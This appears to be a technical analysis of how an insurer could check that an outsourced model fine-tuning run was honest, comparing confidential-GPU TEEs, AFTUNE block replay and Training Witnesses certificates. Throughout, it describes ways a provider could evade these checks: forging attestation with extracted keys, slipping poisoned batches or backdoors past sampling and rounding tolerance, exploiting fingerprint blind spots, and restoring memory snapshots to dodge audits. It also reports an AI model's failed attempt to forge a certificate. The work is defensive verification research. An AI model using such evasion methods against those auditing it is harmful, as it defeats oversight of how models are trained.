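If all the training happens inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), one signature covers all 100,000 steps. The provider can't insert seven bad steps without breaking the TEE's protection. The insurer doesn't need checkpoints, a tolerance or a random sample, and the provider can't read the letters. However, every processor that handles the letters or the weights in readable form must be inside the protected area.

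The alternative is to train on ordinary GPUs and use a TEE only to replay a sample afterwards. This works with any accelerator, but it brings back the problems of sampling and rounding, and it doesn't hide the letters from the provider during training.

Jin and colleagues chose to replay samples because they consider training large models inside a TEE impractical. In their test, training a small image classifier entirely inside a protected area of an ordinary processor took 210.7 seconds, compared with 6.8 seconds normally. This slowdown is a strong argument against training on protected CPUs, but it is little evidence about protected GPUs, which have improved a great deal.

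### Confidential GPUs in 2026

Large models usually train on several GPUs, which constantly exchange gradients and other results. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that Nvidia's Hopper generation can put eight GPUs in one protected virtual machine but leaves the traffic between them unencrypted, and that the newer Blackwell generation encrypts it.

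Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the cost on a server with eight Blackwell B200 GPUs. They ran each training job with and without protection on the same machine:

| Model | Time per step, unprotected | Time per step, protected | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, bfloat16 | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
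| The same model, 8-bit floating point | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| About 43 billion parameters, mixture of experts (each token uses only part of the model) | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

They attribute the whole increase to encrypting the traffic between GPUs, since the calculations ran at normal speed. They work for Confidential.ai, a company that presumably has an interest in low figures, but the paired runs are a fair way to measure the overhead.

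Earlier results were much worse. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that protected training on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long as unprotected training on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL. The GPUs exchanged gradients in many small messages, each of which had to be encrypted and authenticated separately. Sending fewer, larger messages reduced the factor for GPT-2-XL to 3.03. Blackwell GPUs have dedicated circuits for encrypting this traffic, which probably explains much of the improvement since then.

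The insurer may be able to avoid this traffic by training on a single GPU. With AdamW, the full training state of its 8-billion-parameter model takes up to 96 gigabytes, and a B200 has 183 gigabytes of usable memory. The main remaining slowdown is a delay of about 12 microseconds whenever the processor sends the GPU an operation, which adds at most about 0.12 seconds to a training step with 10,000 operations. Asad and Grunseid didn't test training on a single GPU, so the insurer should ask for a trial run.

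Training across several servers is harder. With protection on, network cards can't read and write GPU memory directly, so data must pass through each server's main processor. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how this affects performance. Nvidia has responded with a larger protected unit, the Vera Rubin NVL72, which it announced in January 2026. According to VentureBeat, it encrypts all traffic within a rack of 72 GPUs. The insurer needs far fewer GPUs than that, but a leading company's training run uses thousands.

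### Physical attacks

In 2025, several groups of researchers showed that people with physical access to a server can defeat these protections. One of the attacks, TEE.fail, uses equipment that costs less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek. It works against the latest Intel and AMD systems and also undermines attestation for Nvidia's GPUs, which relies on the CPU's TEE.

The most serious consequence for an audit is forgery. Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor* that on Intel machines such an attacker can extract the key that signs attestation reports. A provider with that key could train however it liked on ordinary GPUs, then sign a report saying that the agreed program ran in a protected machine. Every check the insurer made would pass. The provider could also use one stolen key to forge reports for many customers, so the attack might pay even if it saves only a few hundred dollars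 per job.

A fix seems unlikely soon. Sakurai writes that the chip makers would have to redesign their processors' memory encryption, and SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to address the attack. Chip makers generally don't promise protection against attacks like this. In its white paper, for example, Nvidia includes protection against "basic" physical attacks but not "sophisticated" ones, although a device costing under $1,000 makes that distinction less reassuring.

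Attestation is therefore much stronger evidence if the provider doesn't hold the machine. Suppose the provider rents its servers from a large cloud company. To forge a report, it would need a key from a machine it can open up, but the insurer could reject reports from any machine outside the cloud company's data centres. In the method Sakurai describes, the cloud company signs a certificate for the unique identity number of each of its processors, and the client compares that number with the one in the attestation report. The comparison takes about five milliseconds.

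The insurer would then have to trust the cloud company not to attack its own hardware, which is reasonable if that company has nothing to gain from a bad claims model. The method doesn't help if the provider owns the data centre, because the provider would be vouching for itself. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can access the certified machines.

Keeping the provider away from the hardware isn't always enough either. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the secret from which AMD's first SEV-SNP processors derive their attestation keys. The insurer should therefore also specify which chip generations it will accept.

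### AFTUNE: replaying blocks in a protected processor

Jin and colleagues designed AFTUNE for closed models, whose weights the client may not see. An ordinary replay of the training would expose those weights to the auditor, so AFTUNE runs the replay inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) on the provider's premises and gives the client only the verdict.

A large model doesn't fit in the TEE's memory, which was 16 gigabytes in the tests, so AFTUNE divides the training into blocks. Each block covers a few neighbouring layers for a few consecutive steps. If the insurer's model has 32 layers, blocks of four layers and eight steps divide the run into 8 × 12,500 = 100,000 blocks.

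To replay one block on its own, the TEE needs to know everything that entered it. The provider therefore records two kinds of data:

- at each border between groups of layers, for every step, the activations (the numbers that one layer passes up to the next) and the gradients that come back down;
- at the borders between groups of steps, the parameters and the optimizer's state.

Neighbouring blocks share their borders, so the provider stores each border once. It also sends the client a hash of everything it records. Hashing so much data in sequence would delay the training, so the GPU cuts each array into pieces of a few thousand numbers and hashes them in parallel. The processor then hashes the list of results.

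The audit takes place after training:

1. The client chooses a block.
2. The TEE loads the block's starting parameters, optimizer state and border data, and checks their hashes.
3. It recomputes the activations, the gradients and the updates.
4. It compares the results with the record, allows for rounding, and reports a pass or a failure.

The provider computes all of these hashes itself, so a block's inputs may be false even if their hashes match. Those inputs have to be verified through the blocks below, above and before it. This chain of checks ends at the client's own data and a hash of the base model that the provider published before agreeing to the job. The provider can't choose either of these for a particular client.

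**Costs.** Jin and colleagues tested AFTUNE on Qwen3-14B, a language model with 14 billion parameters:

| Block size | Extra training time | Storage per 2,048 examples | Time to replay a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 4 steps | 28% | 304 GB | 30 s |
| 4 layers, 8 steps | 17% | 206 GB | 78 s |
| 4 layers, 16 steps | 11% | 179 GB | 122 s |

These figures are for plain gradient descent. AdamW takes more time and storage because the provider also has to save and hash its running averages. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with blocks of four layers and eight steps, switching to AdamW raised the extra time from 21% to 33% and the storage from 146 to 207 gigabytes.

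Storage would be the insurer's biggest problem. Its run processes 3.2 million examples, counting each letter four times. If the letters are about as long as the texts in the test, full fine-tuning with AdamW would produce about 320 terabytes of records. LoRA would reduce this only to about 180 terabytes, because activations and gradients take up most of the space. The LoRA checkpoints for ReplayAudit would take 1.2 terabytes, but the larger records make it possible to replay a few layers at a time.

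**Detection.** Jin and colleagues used the standard sampling formula to calculate the chance of catching different deviations. The figures below are for 128 steps of training on the Llama model, with blocks of four layers and eight steps:

| Deviation | Blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping half the steps | 5% | 99.3% |
| Skipping a quarter of the steps | 5% | 87.3% |
| Poisoning 10% of the examples | 20% | 35.9% |
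| Poisoning 10% of the examples | 10%, all at the input | 97.8% |
| Replacing every layer at one step | 20% | 87.3% |
| Changing 20% of the parameters | 30% | 51.4% |
| Changing 10% of the parameters | 50% | 50.0% |

Poisoned data enter the model through its lowest layers, so only the blocks at the input are certain to contradict the client's data. These blocks make up about an eighth of the total, so checking 10% of all blocks is enough to cover most of them. Thinner blocks make changes to the parameters easier to detect, because the same change then affects more blocks. With two layers per block, the chance of detection in the last row rises from 50.0% to 74.9%.

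The insurer's run is almost 800 times as long, so a single bad step is a much smaller fraction of it. Replacing every layer at one step would affect eight of its 100,000 blocks, and a 1% sample would catch that only about 8% of the time. A provider could also fit seven consecutive poisoned batches into one group of eight steps, so only one input block would be wrong.

To be sure of catching this, the insurer would have to check all 12,500 input blocks. Replaying a block took 34 seconds with LoRA and batches of 16, so with the insurer's batches of 32, the whole check would probably take about ten days in one TEE, or one day across ten TEEs. The check would still miss a provider that feeds in the right letters but trains the model towards altered replies, because the comparison with the correct reply happens in the top layers, so the insurer should check the output blocks too.

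The TEE runs on a different processor from the training, so their results can differ by rounding errors. Jin and colleagues examined whether a provider could hide a deliberate change among these errors, and reached opposite conclusions for inference (using a finished model to answer queries) and training.

The tolerance is too loose for inference in bfloat16. Changes to the activations that were large enough to alter the model's answer were often no larger than ordinary rounding errors, so no threshold could separate the two. Using 32-bit numbers made the rounding errors 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, which made it possible to set a threshold that did.

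In tests, bfloat16 was precise enough for auditing training, because planting a backdoor or changing a chosen answer required parameter changes orders of magnitude larger than the rounding errors in a replay.

This is less reassuring for a long run, where small changes can add up unnoticed. The tests measured how large a single change has to be, but a provider could spread that change over the insurer's 12,500 groups of steps, making each part thousands of times smaller. The training check also compares activations. Bfloat16 proved too loose for comparing activations in inference, and Jin and colleagues didn't test whether a provider could steer training through them.

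They also leave attacks on the TEE itself out of scope. A provider that extracted the attestation key could sign a passing result for blocks that no TEE had replayed. If the base model is open, the insurer can avoid this risk by replaying the blocks on its own machine.

### Training Witnesses: a signed record made during training

Liu and Sharma built their system, Training Witnesses, mainly for researchers who want to show others what data a model was trained on. It checks random steps while the training is still running, on the trainer's own GPUs. The verifier only has to read the resulting certificate, which takes an ordinary processor. A signing program runs alongside the training and does the following at each step:

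1. It records short fingerprints of the parameters, the optimizer's state and the batch.
2. The GPUs carry out the step, and the program records fingerprints of the new parameters and optimizer state.
3. The program uses a secret and the records so far to decide at random whether to check the step. It checks about 1% of them.
4. If it checks the step, it reruns the declared training code from the same starting point and compares the results.
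5. It signs the record, which includes a hash of the previous one, with a key that it uses only once.

The system also stores hashes of short passages from each batch, so a verifier can check whether a particular text was in the declared training data.

Training a language model with 2.02 billion parameters took at most 1.19 times as long with the system as without it, and used at most 1.11 times as much GPU memory. The system can run at every step because it computes a fingerprint of the parameters quickly, by multiplying each weight matrix by a fixed random matrix with far fewer columns and hashing the small result.

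For example, if a row of three weights is multiplied by a single column (1, 2, 2), changing one weight always changes the result, but adding 2 to the first weight and subtracting 1 from the second changes it by 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0. In general, if the random matrix has *l* columns, a change that leaves the fingerprint the same must affect at least *l* + 1 weights in some row.

To catch changes that the fingerprint misses, the system also compares one randomly chosen weight exactly whenever it replays a step. This works against changes that affect a large share of the model, but the guarantee is very weak against changes to only a few weights. If the random matrices had 40 columns, a provider could in theory change 41 of the 2.02 billion weights without affecting the fingerprint. Even if the system replayed that step, the comparison would have about a 1 in 49 million chance of finding the change.

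Liu and Sharma argue from experiments that such changes can't have much effect. They let an attacker adjust a 100-million-parameter model to evade the fingerprint while changing the model's output on chosen texts. The fingerprint still detected every change that had a meaningful effect. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from one small model and one kind of attack.

In tests with undeclared data scattered across the run, the system almost always caught amounts large enough for effective poisoning. Because it checks only 1% of the steps, it would usually miss cheating confined to a few steps.

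### Relying on obfuscated software

A client can trust the certificate only if the signing program is secure, because a trainer who could copy the program's secret keys could sign a false record of any run. In their mathematical proof, Liu and Sharma assume that the program is protected by a secure attestation method, such as a virtual machine that produces a cryptographic proof of what it ran.

The version they released doesn't use one, because it would be too slow. Instead, it contains an obfuscated program, whose code and keys are scrambled to make them hard to understand or extract. Liu and Sharma call it an engineering assumption that the trainer can't imitate this program, extract its code or modify it unnoticed. The proof covers the software people run only if this assumption holds.

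The assumption is weak when the trainer owns the machine. The trainer can stop the program at any point, read its memory and run it again as often as it likes. Obfuscation slows this work, but nobody has shown that it makes the work infeasible. Part of the system also shares a Python process with the trainer's code, and Liu and Sharma call their tamper protection there "best-effort".

In a test of the system, an AI model, Kimi K3, had eight hours to produce a false certificate and failed. The researchers acknowledge that this was a minimal test and that they didn't commission a professional audit. A skilled team with months to work, or a stronger AI model, could well succeed.

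A trainer might not need to break the obfuscation. It could save a copy of the program's memory, try a bad step and see whether the program selects it for checking. If so, it could restore the copy and do the step honestly. Single-use keys wouldn't prevent this, because restoring the memory also restores the old key. The rules allow only one attempt per run, but the verifier wouldn't see the abandoned step. Liu and Sharma's scheme already sends the records to a server during training, so the server could prevent this by supplying a new random number for each step after receiving that step's fingerprints.

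Running the signing program inside a TEE would be a stronger defence than obfuscating it. To defeat the TEE, a provider would need a flaw in the chip or physical access to a suitable machine, whereas anyone who cracks the obfuscated program can share the method with every other trainer as a download. But if the provider also has protected GPUs, it could put the whole training run inside the TEE for about the same cost, and the insurer would no longer depend on a 1% sample.
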